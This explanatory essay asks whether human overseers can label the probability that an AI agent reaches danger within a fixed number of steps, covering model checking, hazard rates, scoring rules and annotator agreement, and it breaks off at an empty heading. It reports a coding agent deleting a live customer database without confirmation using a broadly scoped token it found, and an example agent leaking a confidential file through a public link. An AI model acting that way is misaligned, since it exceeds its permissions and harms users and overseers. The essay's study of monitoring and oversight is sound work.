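# Can human overseers judge the probability that an AI system fails within a set number of steps?

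## The question put to overseers

In human oversight of an AI system, a person watches the system or reads a record of its actions, and judges whether it can safely continue. Much of this work now concerns agents, which are AI models with tools to run code, call outside services and send messages. An agent can take hundreds of actions in one session, more than most people will read, so developers also build monitors, which are programs that follow the agent and raise an alarm. Developers train some monitors on labels, which are the recorded answers of human overseers, including paid annotators.

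Asking overseers "Is this dangerous?" gives a monitor little to learn from, because almost anything an agent does could end badly with some probability. Research on formal safety guarantees uses numerical limits instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) accepts, as one form of guarantee, an upper bound on the probability that a system violates its specification. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), recommends the same kind of bound for agents, such as requiring that the probability of accessing data without prior authentication be less than 0.01. To provide labels for such a scheme, overseers have to judge whether the probability that a system reaches danger within k steps is at least α.

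### One agent, one database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reported that the agent (Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting the database, without asking for confirmation. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. According to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's machine with the widest scope Railway offers and sent a single command that deleted a storage volume. Railway later recovered the data.

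Suppose an overseer had been looking at that session when the credential error appeared. Put in full, the question would have been:

> If nobody steps in from this point on, is the probability at least 10% that within its next 100 tool calls the agent will delete live customer data that nobody told it to delete?

Someone has to settle each part of that sentence before an answer can be right or wrong.

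*Danger* is the set of states or events that count as failure, and it has to be defined before runs are labelled because the label depends on it. At PocketOS, an unauthorised deletion went through and customers lost service for more than a day, but nobody permanently lost data. That run should be labelled a yes for an overseer who counts the deletion or the outage as failure, and a no for one who counts only permanent data loss. The reported facts also changed, as the founder first wrote that three months of reservations were gone, then confirmed two days after the incident that they were back. Railway has since changed its system to hold every deletion for 48 hours and let the customer undo it, so the same command from the same agent would now have a different outcome.

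A *step* is one action by the system or one fixed unit of time. The tool call is a natural choice for agents, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used it as the unit for analysing close to a million actions by its customers' agents. Clock time works badly in a case like this one, because the deletion took nine seconds and would fit inside a single one-minute step. The *horizon*, k, is the number of steps the question covers.

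The *probability* of danger here is the share of runs in which danger occurs at least once within k steps, where a run is one execution of the system from a given starting point. If someone restarted the agent many times from the moment of the credential error, the runs would differ because language models usually pick their words partly at random and because the surroundings vary. The question includes the words "with nobody stepping in" because the overseer's answer can affect what happens. If intervention counts as part of the run, and someone stops the agent because the overseer answered yes, the danger never happens and the answer becomes false. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls it sampled had a human in the loop in some way. The question therefore has to state which safeguards stay in place.

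The *threshold*, α, is the probability at or above which the right answer is yes. In symbols the question is

P(danger within k steps) ≥ α

and computer scientists have a formal language for writing it down, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). An ordinary temporal logic can express that something eventually happens on a path through a system's states. PCTL, as *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) sets it out, adds an operator that requires the probability of such a path to lie in a given range, along with a version of "until" that carries a step limit. "Danger within k steps" becomes "true until danger, in at most k steps", and the probability operator around it demands a value of at least α. Some monitors, such as *ProbGuard* (2025), evaluate formulas of this kind on a learned model of the agent and ask no person at all.

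### Why the horizon has an end

Without a set number of steps, the question becomes whether the agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that no algorithm can answer this for every agent. In that paper, misbehaviour means a breach of corrigibility (roughly, staying open to correction and shutdown), but the argument works for any danger an agent can cause by an action.

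The proof relies on the undecidability of the halting problem, which means that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A perfect checker would take any agent and any environment and report, after a finite time, whether the probability of misbehaviour is above zero. For any program, one can build an agent that runs the program internally, does nothing else while it runs, and performs one forbidden action if it stops. In an environment where nothing happens, this agent misbehaves at some point if and only if the program stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

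The agent in the proof is contrived, and the theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. But it does mean that overseers have no procedure that can correctly determine, for every agent, whether it will ever fail.

A limit on the number of steps removes this obstacle because every run ends. If each step has finitely many possible outcomes, one could in principle check every run of that length for danger, but with ten outcomes per step and 100 steps there are 10^100 runs. Nayebi gives a method that needs far less computation. He defines an agent as safe if the probability that it misbehaves within a fixed horizon of H steps is exactly zero. The checker simulates the agent repeatedly for up to H steps, records whether it misbehaved in each run, adds some random noise to the records for privacy, and reports "safe" if their average is below 1/4.

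The definition and the test don't quite match. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs is unsafe by the definition, but it will normally pass the test because its average will be near 0.01. The proof allows the estimate to be off by as much as 1/2. More runs narrow the gap but don't close it. If the true probability of misbehavior is one in a million, a thousand runs will all be free of misbehavior 99.9% of the time. A finite number of runs can distinguish probabilities that are some distance apart, but not zero from almost zero.

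Statistical model checking is a field built around this limitation. In *Statistical Model Checking*, Legay and Delahaye (2010) describe simulating a system for finitely many runs, then using a hypothesis test to infer whether the probability of some property is above or below a threshold. A time limit helps here as well, because finite sample runs are enough to decide a bounded property, as *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) notes. The tests usually assume an "indifference region" around the threshold. *Statistical Model Checking based Analysis of Biological Networks* (2018) explains that the test cannot decide between above and below inside this region. With α at 10% and a margin of two percentage points, a test can distinguish systems at 8% or less from systems at 12% or more, but it gives no guarantee for those in between. The number of runs needed depends on both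 α and the margin. A threshold of zero leaves no room below it for a margin, which is a good reason to set α above zero. Another is that hardly any useful agent with access to a live database has zero risk.

There is a more practical reason to keep horizons short. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that test results are weak support for long-horizon guarantees, because the inputs a system receives are likely to drift away from those its developers tested.

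### How risk grows with the number of steps

The per-step hazard, h, is the probability that danger occurs at the next step, given that it has not occurred yet. Suppose for now that h is the same at every step. The agent gets through one step safely with probability 1−h, through two with probability (1−h)², and through k with probability (1−h)^k. The cumulative risk, meaning the probability that danger occurs at least once within the horizon, is whatever remains:

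1 − (1−h)^k

If h = 0.001, a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure per tool call, the cumulative risk is about 9.5% over 100 steps and about 63% over 1,000. With α = 10%, the right answer is no at 105 steps (9.97%) and yes at 106 (10.06%), even though the agent hasn't changed. Multiplying h by the number of steps, k, gives a fair estimate when the risk is small (10% instead of 9.5% at 100 steps) but a poor one when it is large (100% instead of 63% at 1,000 steps).

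The answer is also sensitive to h, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between one in a thousand and one in two thousand.

| Per-step hazard | Risk over 100 steps | Risk over 1,000 steps | First step at which the answer is yes (α = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4.9% | 39% | 211 |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | 106 |
| 0.002 | 18% | 86% | 53 |

The formula also supports using a bounded horizon. For any constant hazard above zero, the cumulative risk approaches 100% as k grows. Over an unlimited horizon, every such system would therefore be labeled "yes", and the label would not distinguish one from another.

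Real hazards probably vary from step to step. To calculate the cumulative risk, one multiplies the steps' survival probabilities together and subtracts the product from 1. Suppose an agent spends 99 steps reading files, each with a hazard of 0.0001, and one step with a hazard of 0.1, when it meets an error with a powerful token within reach. Its cumulative risk is 10.9%, nearly all of it from that one step.

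The evidence on whether agents have a constant hazard concerns failure at tasks, not danger. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard for each minute a human would need for the task fitted data on 170 tasks from the research organisation METR about as well as METR's own curve did. Under that model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord later abandoned the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that the hazard probably falls during a task.

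Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that success curves of this type can't establish a falling hazard either. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a hazard of 0.002 per step and the other half carry none. The average hazard among the runs still going starts at 0.001 and falls as runs on the hazardous tasks fail, even though the hazard within each task stays constant. The average risk of failure over 1,000 steps is 43%, whereas a constant hazard of 0.001 on every task would give 63%. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish a hazard that falls within tasks from one that differs between them. Zhao applied that method to METR's data. In one release, the results for five frontier models counted against a constant or falling hazard, under assumptions that can't be checked against the data. In another, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human task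 times. The constant-hazard formula is therefore best treated as a baseline. It gives a definite right answer to compare people's intuitions with, but it may be inaccurate for any given agent.

### What would count as a good answer

Four terms from the study of forecasting describe how good a set of probability judgements is. In a hypothetical set of ten runs, two end in danger, so the *base rate*, how often the event happens in a relevant class of past cases, is 20%. Three overseers each give a probability of danger for every run in advance.

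| Overseer | The two runs that ended in danger | The eight runs that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% each | 20% each | 0.160 |
| B | 90% each | 50% each | 0.202 |
| C | 50% each | 50% for two, 0% for six | 0.100 |

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A is calibrated, since two in ten of the runs given 20% ended in danger. So is C, with two of the four runs given 50% and none of the six given 0%. B is not: none of the runs given 50% ended badly. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that end in danger than to those that don't. B does this perfectly, C does it fairly well, and A, who repeats the base rate every time, does not do it at all. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. For A it is (2 ×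 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16. The score rewards both qualities at once, and here B's poor calibration costs more than perfect discrimination earns. (Ten runs would be far too few to judge a real overseer.)

If α is 10%, the answer is yes all ten times for both A and B, so a monitor trained on these labels would learn nothing about which runs are worse.

A base rate's usefulness depends on which events are counted and which cases are grouped together. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its sampled tool calls were irreversible, and counted an email to a customer among them. With h = 0.008, the formula gives a session of 100 calls a 55% chance of containing at least one irreversible action. An overseer who takes "irreversible" to mean "dangerous" should then answer yes about a fairly ordinary session. But the calls came from thousands of customers with very different uses, and Anthropic could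 not link them into sessions, so the 55% may not describe any actual agent.

### The argument for relying on human labels

The case for training a monitor on human answers to this question, and then trusting it, rests on five premises:

1. Annotators agree on which states and events count as danger.
2. Their answers move correctly with k.
3. Their probabilities near α match frequencies: of the situations they put at about 10%, about one in ten ends in danger.
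4. A yes reports that the probability is at least α, and not that the overseer would like someone to intervene.
5. The skill carries over to AI systems from the subjects on which people have acquired it.

If all five requirements hold, a label is an answer to the formal question, apart from some noise near the threshold. People could meet some of the requirements and fail others.

Without the first, two overseers can agree about everything the agent is likely to do and still give opposite labels, as with deletion and permanent loss at PocketOS. Part of the second can be checked without data. Any run that reaches danger within 100 steps has also reached it within 1,000, so answering yes for the short horizon and no for the long one is contradictory whatever the hazard is. Getting the size of the change right is harder because it requires knowing something about h.

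The third premise only requires overseers to judge correctly whether a risk is above α, which is a weaker requirement than calibration across the whole scale. If α is 10%, an overseer who estimates a 90% risk at 60% still gives the right label, while one who estimates a 15% risk at 5% gives the wrong label, even though the first estimate is off by 30 percentage points and the second by only 10.

The fourth is awkward because an overseer can have a good reason to break it. If pausing the agent costs $100 in lost work and a deleted database costs $100,000, pausing is worthwhile once the probability of deletion passes 0.1%, a hundredth of the question's 10% threshold. An overseer who estimates 1% and answers yes for this reason is right to favor a pause but has given the wrong label, because 1% is below the threshold.

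As for the fifth, people learn to judge risk mostly from things they have watched fail many times and from other people, whose reasons they can guess. Abdelwahab says that a human who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. An overseer who saw the credential error and asked what a careful engineer would do next might well have put the chance that the agent would delete a database close to zero.

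## How an answer can be checked

Suppose the probability of danger within the horizon is 2% and α is 1%. The right answer is yes, but no danger follows in 98% of runs, so anyone who judged the answer by the outcome would nearly always mark it wrong. A run without danger is weak evidence either way, because its probability is 98% if the risk is 2% and 99.5% if the risk is 0.5%. A run that ends in danger is stronger evidence, since it is four times as likely at a 2% risk as at a 0.5% risk. It is still not conclusive. When the risk is 0.5% and the correct answer is no, danger still follows in an average of one run in 200.

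There are three ways to check an overseer's answer. The first is to run the system many times from the same state and count how often it fails. The second is to collect many different cases that received the same answer and count how often failure followed. The third is to look for contradictions between the overseer's answers to related questions, which doesn't require observing any outcomes.

### Running the system again

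If each run independently has probability p of reaching danger, the probability that none of n runs does is (1−p)^n. When none does, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. That value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Risk to exclude | Runs needed if all are clean | Runs needed if one ends in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
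| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Checking one label with 2,995 runs of 100 tool calls each takes almost 300,000 tool calls. The test also often fails to confirm correct answers. If the true risk is 0.5% and α is 1%, the correct answer is "no", but the chance of 299 clean runs in a row is only 22%.

High risks can be confirmed with far fewer runs. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that brings a moving humanoid robot to a halt, and estimators that predict whether the halt will succeed. The team tested the controller in simulation on 59 clips of walking, dancing, fighting and running, triggering the stop near the riskiest moment of each clip and running each clip ten times. Five clips failed in at least seven of their ten runs. If a clip's true risk were 10%, it would fail that often in only about one of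 every 100,000 sets of ten runs, so "yes" is clearly right for those five at α = 10%. Another 45 clips never failed, but ten runs without a failure only lower the upper bound on a clip's risk to 26%, which is too high to confirm a "no" for any one of them.

Someone must also restore the starting point before each repeated run. For a coding agent, that means restoring its conversation so far, the files, the access tokens and the replies of every outside service, and providing a copy of the database that the agent can safely destroy.

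### Cases close to the threshold

In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, Younes and Simmons accept either answer when the true probability lies in an indifference region from α − δ to α + δ, where δ is the chosen margin.

Some gap of this kind is unavoidable. A test that returns yes 95% of the time when the risk is just above α will also return yes about 95% of the time when the risk is just below α, where the right answer is no. At the threshold the two error rates add up to 100%, so both can be small only for risks that are some distance apart.

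If the tester wants at most a 5% chance of error on each side, the number of runs is roughly

2.7 × α(1−α) / δ²

With α at 10% and a margin of two percentage points, the check requires about 600 runs. Halving the margin quadruples the number, to about 2,400. With α at 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the check requires about 6,700 runs.

Younes and Simmons reduce the number of runs needed by using Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, in which the tester decides after every run whether to stop. Suppose the choice is between a risk of 8% and one of 12%. A run that ends in danger is 1.5 times as likely at 12% as at 8%, and a clean run is 0.957 times as likely. The tester multiplies these ratios together and chooses 12% if the product reaches 19, or 8% if it falls to 1/19. Eight dangerous runs in a row are enough to choose 12%, and 67 clean runs in a row are enough to choose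 8%. By Wald's approximations, the test takes about 74 runs on average for a system with a true risk of 1%, about 310 at 8%, and about 480 just under 10%. The model-checking program PRISM includes this test.

A different test wouldn't save many runs, because when the risk is exactly 8% or 12%, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer on average. Two overseers who put a case at 9.5% and 10.5% will give opposite labels at α = 10%, and finding out which of them is closer would take nearly 10,000 runs. It makes more sense to mark such a case as undecided than to do that many runs.

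All of this assumes that someone can tell whether a finished run reached danger. Younes and Simmons adapted the test to runs that may be recorded wrongly, which usually means doing more runs. At low thresholds, though, wrong records can make the test impossible. Suppose a checker may record danger by mistake in up to 1% of harmless runs. A system with a true risk of 0.8% could then show danger in as many as 1.8% of its runs, while one with a true risk of 1.2% might show it in only 1.2%, so no number of runs can reliably show which system is riskier.

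### Grouping different cases

Labels can also be checked on many cases that each ran once, which is more practical than running every case 299 times. If the labels are right, then apart from chance, danger follows in at least a fraction α of the cases labelled "yes" and in less than a fraction α of those labelled "no". By the same arithmetic as before, 299 independent "no" cases without any danger exclude an average risk of 1%.

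But this is only an average. Suppose overseers answer no to 1,000 cases at α = 1%, where 900 carry no risk and 100 carry a 5% risk. The average risk is 0.5%, so the group passes even though 100 of the labels are wrong. The check can therefore prove that some labels in a group are wrong, but not that all of them are right.

Sorting the cases more finely helps. Long and colleagues gave each clip a difficulty score before triggering any stops. The stop failed in 9 of 510 trials on clips with low scores and in 45 of 50 trials on clips with the highest scores. But those 9 failures could come from 51 clips that each carry a small risk, or from 50 safe clips and one on which the stop nearly always fails. Only the repeated runs of each clip can distinguish these two possibilities.

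### A bet that makes yes honest

Paying overseers whenever their answer matches the outcome can encourage wrong answers. Overseers paid this way earn more on average by answering yes only if the risk is above 50%, whatever threshold α the question specifies. If the risk is 2% and α is 1%, the correct answer is yes, but overseers would learn to answer no.

A bet can put the threshold where it belongs. An overseer who answers yes wins 1−α if danger occurs and loses α if it doesn't, and one who answers no gets nothing either way. The expected value of a yes is

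p(1−α) − (1−p)α = p − α

which is positive exactly when the risk is above the threshold. With α at 10% and $100 as the unit, a yes wins $90 or loses $10. It is worth $5 on average to an overseer who puts the risk at 15%, and costs $5 on average to one who puts it at 5%.

The bet gives overseers little reason to work hard on close cases, because wrongly saying no when the probability is 11% gives up only $1 on average. It also assumes that overseers care only about their average winnings. One who hates losing money might say no anyway, because saying yes means losing $10 about nine times in ten. Such preferences also distort the standard scores for probabilities, to different degrees. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* finds that in many situations they distort the logarithmic score least.

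We can turn the bet into a score by comparing the overseer with someone who knows the outcome in advance. That person would win 1−α whenever danger was coming and would otherwise not bet. The overseer falls short of this by α for a false alarm, by 1−α for a missed danger, and by zero in all other cases. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows that every score that rewards honest probabilities is a weighted mixture of these threshold scores. This extends a result for yes-or-no events that was known from earlier work, including Mark Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989).

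*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) explains the result with the example of an umbrella. Alice loses 3 units if it rains and she has no umbrella, and 2 if she carries one on a dry day, so she should take it when the chance of rain is above 2/5. She should take it whether she puts the chance at 41% or 99%, so a score based only on this threshold rates both estimates the same. If she doesn't know which decision she will face, she has to average over the possible thresholds. Weighting them all equally gives the Brier score, while the logarithmic score puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.

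The three hypothetical overseers from the previous section show why the choice matters. A gave every run the base rate of 20%, B gave the dangerous runs 90% and the safe ones 50%, and C was calibrated and ranked the runs fairly well.

| Overseer | Average loss at α = 10% | Average loss at α = 60% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.08 | 0 | 0.202 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.100 |

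B has the worst Brier score but makes no mistakes at a threshold of 60%. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting the loss at every threshold, because a forecaster who does at least as well as another at every threshold is at least as good under every honest score. When α is fixed, the loss at that α is the figure to use. Weather services have a similar problem with warnings, because many of their measures reward changing the threshold from case to case. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) describes this problem and proposes scores that keep the threshold fixed.

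### Answers that contradict each other

A coherence test compares several answers about the same situation, so it can be run without knowing whether the system failed. A yes at 100 steps requires a yes at 1,000, and a no at α = 5% requires a no at α = 10%. A yes must also stay a yes when the definition of danger is widened, because the probability that an agent deletes data or causes an outage is at least the probability that it deletes data.

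These tests can be strict. Three horizons and three thresholds give nine yes-or-no questions and 512 possible sets of answers, of which only 20 are coherent. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would pass less than 4% of the time.

An overseer whose answers are incoherent can end up accepting threshold bets that together guarantee a loss. An overseer who says yes at 10% should accept a bet that wins $90 if danger occurs and loses $10 if it doesn't. If the same overseer says no at 5%, they should also take the other side of the 5% bet, which loses $95 if danger occurs and wins $5 if it doesn't. Together the two bets lose $5 whatever happens. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, note that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea of coherence through both gambling and a squared-error score. They then give conditions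 under which other scores that reward honest forecasts can replace squared error.

An overseer who knows nothing can pass all of these coherence tests by answering no to every question, so the tests can expose bad labels but can't confirm good ones.

### Learning a probability from single outcomes

A monitor can learn to estimate probabilities from the results of single runs, without being given any probabilities in training. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained one this way in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*. A humanoid robot falls over if someone cuts its power, so in an emergency stop a fallback controller has to move it into a stable standing pose. The monitor estimates the probability that a stop begun now would succeed within a time limit, without a fall or a collision. A state counts as "stoppable" if this probability is at least α. The overseer has to judge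 the same kind of probability, but for failure instead of success.

To produce labels, Sun and colleagues placed a simulated robot in a state from its normal operation, ran the fallback once and recorded "safe" or "unsafe". They trained a neural network on these labels with a cross-entropy loss. A network that gives danger a probability of q pays −ln q if danger occurs and −ln(1−q) if it doesn't. Suppose 100 states look identical to the network and three of them end in danger. It has to give all 100 the same q, and its total loss,

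−3 ln q − 97 ln(1−q)

is smallest at q = 0.03. The network therefore learns the frequency, although every label it saw was a plain yes or no.

In practice, the number can be wrong if the two kinds of label are weighted differently. Sun and colleagues weighted them differently because unsafe states were rarer. If each dangerous outcome in the example counted ten times, the best q would be 24% instead of 3%, and someone would have to convert it back to 3%.

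Their results also suggest that the monitor's scores weren't probabilities. Raising the cut-off from 0.47 to 0.57 reduced the share of unsafe states the monitor caught from 99.4% to 81.5%, and increased the share of safe states it passed from 62% to 98.9%. If half of the test states were unsafe, these figures imply that about 5% of the states scoring between 0.47 and 0.49 were unsafe, compared with about 79% of those between 0.55 and 0.57. The scores ranked the states sensibly, but a score near 0.5 did not mean a risk near 50%. Because outcomes in the simulation were nearly deterministic, the experiment also hardly tested intermediate probabilities. Long and colleagues trained their stop-probability estimator with squared error and report that it was closely calibrated on movements outside its training data.

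The method works because the labels are outcomes. If the labels were overseers' answers to the threshold question, the same training would recover the share of overseers who answer yes. For example, if 70 out of 100 overseers said that the risk is at least 10%, the network would learn to output 0.7. That number measures how much the overseers agree, and the true risk could be 12% or 90%.

### When nobody sees the outcome

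Checking an answer by repeated runs, grouped cases or bets requires each run to reach either danger or the end of the horizon. When an overseer answers yes, someone often stops the agent before either happens. Levinstein's argument assumes that acting on a probability doesn't change the event. That holds for carrying an umbrella when rain is likely, but not for stopping an agent that is likely to reach danger. If every yes stops the run, the overseer loses α on the threshold bet each time they answer yes, so an overseer who wanted to win money would never give that answer.

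Stopped runs can also corrupt the training data. Suppose 100 situations each carry a 50% risk, and overseers stop 90 of them. Of the ten that continue, five end in danger. If the stopped runs are recorded as safe, the calculated risk is 5%, and a monitor trained on those records will rate these situations as fairly safe. Leaving out the stopped runs gives the correct 50%, but only because all 100 situations carried the same risk. If the risks had varied and the overseers had stopped the worst cases, the remaining runs would understate the risk.

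If an overseer stops a run at step 40 of 100, the run still provides evidence about the first 40 steps. Medical statisticians use data from patients who leave a trial early in a similar way, usually assuming that leaving is unrelated to the patient's risk. That assumption is hard to defend here, since overseers stop runs because they look risky.

One remedy is to take a random sample of the cases where the overseer answered yes and let them continue where the damage doesn't matter. This gives an unbiased but rough estimate of the risk. If two out of ten such runs reach danger, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Another remedy is to replay the situation in a copy. Sun and colleagues recorded states from a real robot and ran the emergency stops from those states in simulation, where a collision does no damage. With a coding agent, one can save the session when the overseer answers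 yes and continue it in a sandbox without intervening.

Replaying a situation in simulation is a reliable check only if the simulation closely matches the real conditions. When Sun and colleagues raised the ground friction in their simulation beyond the range used in training, the share of unsafe states rose from 30.5% to 36.8%, and the monitor caught 74.7% of them, down from 88.8%. The robot had started to trip in ways that were not in the monitor's training data.

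The system may also change before the horizon ends, for instance when a developer updates the model. Long and colleagues limited this problem by having their estimators predict what happens if a fixed stopping controller takes over now. What counts as the right answer then stays the same when the controller for the robot's ordinary movements changes. Performance still depends on which states the training covered. A version trained on walking and running had a fall rate of 1.31% when it took over from a controller that imitates human movements, while a version trained on the imitation controller had a fall rate of 7.99% when it took over from walking and running.

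If the old system is gone, a tester has only its recorded runs as evidence. Legay and Delahaye point out that the tester can then no longer choose the error rates or an indifference region, because those choices determine how many runs to make. Sixty recorded runs without a failure put the upper bound on the failure probability at about 5%, so the tester could not tell whether the old system's risk was below 1%.

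## Whether annotators agree on what counts as danger

Checking an estimated probability of failure requires counting failures, so someone has to decide which runs failed. If two overseers disagree about which runs failed, more runs won't show which of them judged the risk correctly.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose steps all look routine. It finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it, which exposes confidential data. Suppose two overseers read the log just after the agent has moved the file. One judges the probability of danger within the next ten steps to be at least 10%, and the other puts it below 10%.

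The two annotators may disagree about *harm*, with one counting any public link to the file as a leak and the other counting it only if an outsider opens the link. They may disagree about *timing*, because one thinks the damage is done when the file leaves its protected folder and the other thinks no damage is done while someone can still revoke the link. Or they may agree on both but disagree about *probability*, with one putting the chance that the agent creates the link at 30% and the other at 5%.

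In all three cases, one annotator records a yes and the other a no. Watching what the agent does can settle the disagreement about probability, but the other two require a decision about what "danger" covers.

Asking annotators in stages can separate disagreement about what counts as danger from disagreement about how likely it is. They first read finished runs and say whether danger occurred. These runs leave nothing to predict, so annotators who disagree either mean different things by danger or have misread the log. They then mark the step at which the danger occurred, which exposes disagreements about timing. Finally, they estimate probabilities for unfinished runs.

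Disagreements about harm also arise beyond borderline leaks. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, give the example of an agent that has set up a graphics tool and later plans to update a driver for a different job. The update would stop the graphics tool from working, so they want a monitor to flag it as unsafe. An overseer who thinks of danger as leaked or deleted data would probably call it an ordinary bug.

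### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who call nearly every run safe will agree nearly all the time, even if neither reads the logs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected if each annotator had handed out the same number of yeses and noes at random, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here are two hypothetical sets of 100 runs:

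| | Both say danger | Only one says danger | Both say safe | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is common | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Danger is rare | 1 | 10 | 89 | 90% | 89% | 0.11 |

In the second set, each annotator calls six runs dangerous, but they overlap on only one. Observed agreement is still 90%, because it includes the many runs that neither annotator calls dangerous.

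A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators are worse, though. Suppose each annotator independently recognises 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If half of the runs are dangerous, kappa is 0.72. If only 1% are dangerous, kappa falls to 0.13, because about 85% of the runs each annotator flags are false alarms. (In practice they might do worse still, since people tend to miss rare targets.) A kappa measured on a test set with plenty of dangerous runs is therefore a poor guide to agreement in ordinary use, and it helps to publish the counts as well. Kappa is undefined if both annotators call every run safe, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

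Published figures show moderate agreement between people even when there is nothing to predict. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two language models rated the severity of AI models' reasoning and final answers from 1 to 5, using a balanced sample of 80 examples. A score of 4 or more counted as unsafe. For the resulting safe or unsafe labels, the average kappa between two people was 0.62 for reasoning and 0.68 for final answers. If each person called half of the items unsafe, they would have disagreed on about 19% and 16% of them, respectively. Some of this disagreement may come from the cut-off, since scores of 3 and 4 differ by only one point but produce opposite labels.

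The language models agreed with the people slightly more than the people agreed with each other (0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for answers). This could just mean that the models apply the scoring rules more consistently, and it doesn't show that they apply the right ones. Models also don't always agree with each other. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automated safety judges and found kappas of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. The judges showed broadly the same trends when their results were averaged over many samples. That is good enough for comparing AI models, but averaging can't resolve the disagreement for someone who needs a label for one particular run.

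*R-Judge* (2024) provides records of multi-step agent interactions, each labelled safe or unsafe. Trained annotators cross-checked the labels "to ensure unambiguity". This is a sensible way to build a test set, but the final labels don't show how often two annotators would have disagreed if they had worked independently.

### Which step is the dangerous one?

A single label for a whole run doesn't show when danger occurs, so it isn't enough to judge whether a system fails within a set number of steps. Several research groups have therefore begun to label individual steps.

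Lin and colleagues mark the first hazard step, which is the earliest proposed action that would cause a concrete hazardous outcome if the agent carried it out. An action that merely looks sensitive doesn't qualify. For three existing collections of agent runs, GPT-5.1 proposed labels, two people reviewed them independently, and adjudication settled the disagreements. The reviewers chose exactly the same step in 80% to 88% of cases, depending on the collection, and were within one step of each other in 90% to 95%. Kappa was 0.84 to 0.88, but it covered only agreement on whether a run contained a hazard step.

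If two reviewers place the danger one step apart, the difference matters little when the horizon is long. Suppose one puts it at step 40 and the other at step 41, and the horizon is ten steps. They record different outcomes for the question asked after step 30, but the same outcome for the nine questions asked after steps 31 to 39. With a horizon of one step, they would never both record a yes. Disagreeing about whether the run contains any danger is worse, because with the ten-step horizon it changes the outcome for all ten questions.

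These are the best human figures among the step-labelling projects, but they may overstate agreement. The collections already classed whole runs as safe or unsafe, and a model had suggested a step. If the reviewers saw either, some of their agreement came from seeing the same information. Lin and colleagues also excluded runs without a reliable boundary from their timing measures, which an overseer watching a live agent can't do.

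In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) mark three actions in each unsafe run. The *signal* is the first action that makes the risk visible, the *boundary* is the action that violates the policy, and the *last preventable action* is the last point at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. If the agent in the example had emailed its public link to a stranger, moving the file might be the signal, creating the link might be the boundary, and sending the email might be the last preventable action.

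GPT-5.6 Luna made these labels after reading the complete run, and a second model checked them. To validate the labels for the last preventable actions, Gu and colleagues compared how many unsafe runs each of 14 monitors flagged at any point with how many it flagged in time. The two measures ranked the monitors almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.991. This is evidence that the labels weren't generally too early, because early labels would have made many correct warnings count as late. But labels that were too late would pass the same test, and the comparison doesn't measure whether people would choose the same steps.

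Another problem with reading the complete run is that the labels then depend on how it ended. Suppose two runs are identical for their first eight steps, then one agent leaks a file and the other finishes its work properly. Under Gu and colleagues' scheme, step 8 can be a signal in the run that ended badly, while every step of the safe run gets the label "continue". Yet at step 8 the probability of a leak was the same in both. Such labels can record outcomes, but they don't show what an overseer should have answered at the time.

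### Labels made without the ending

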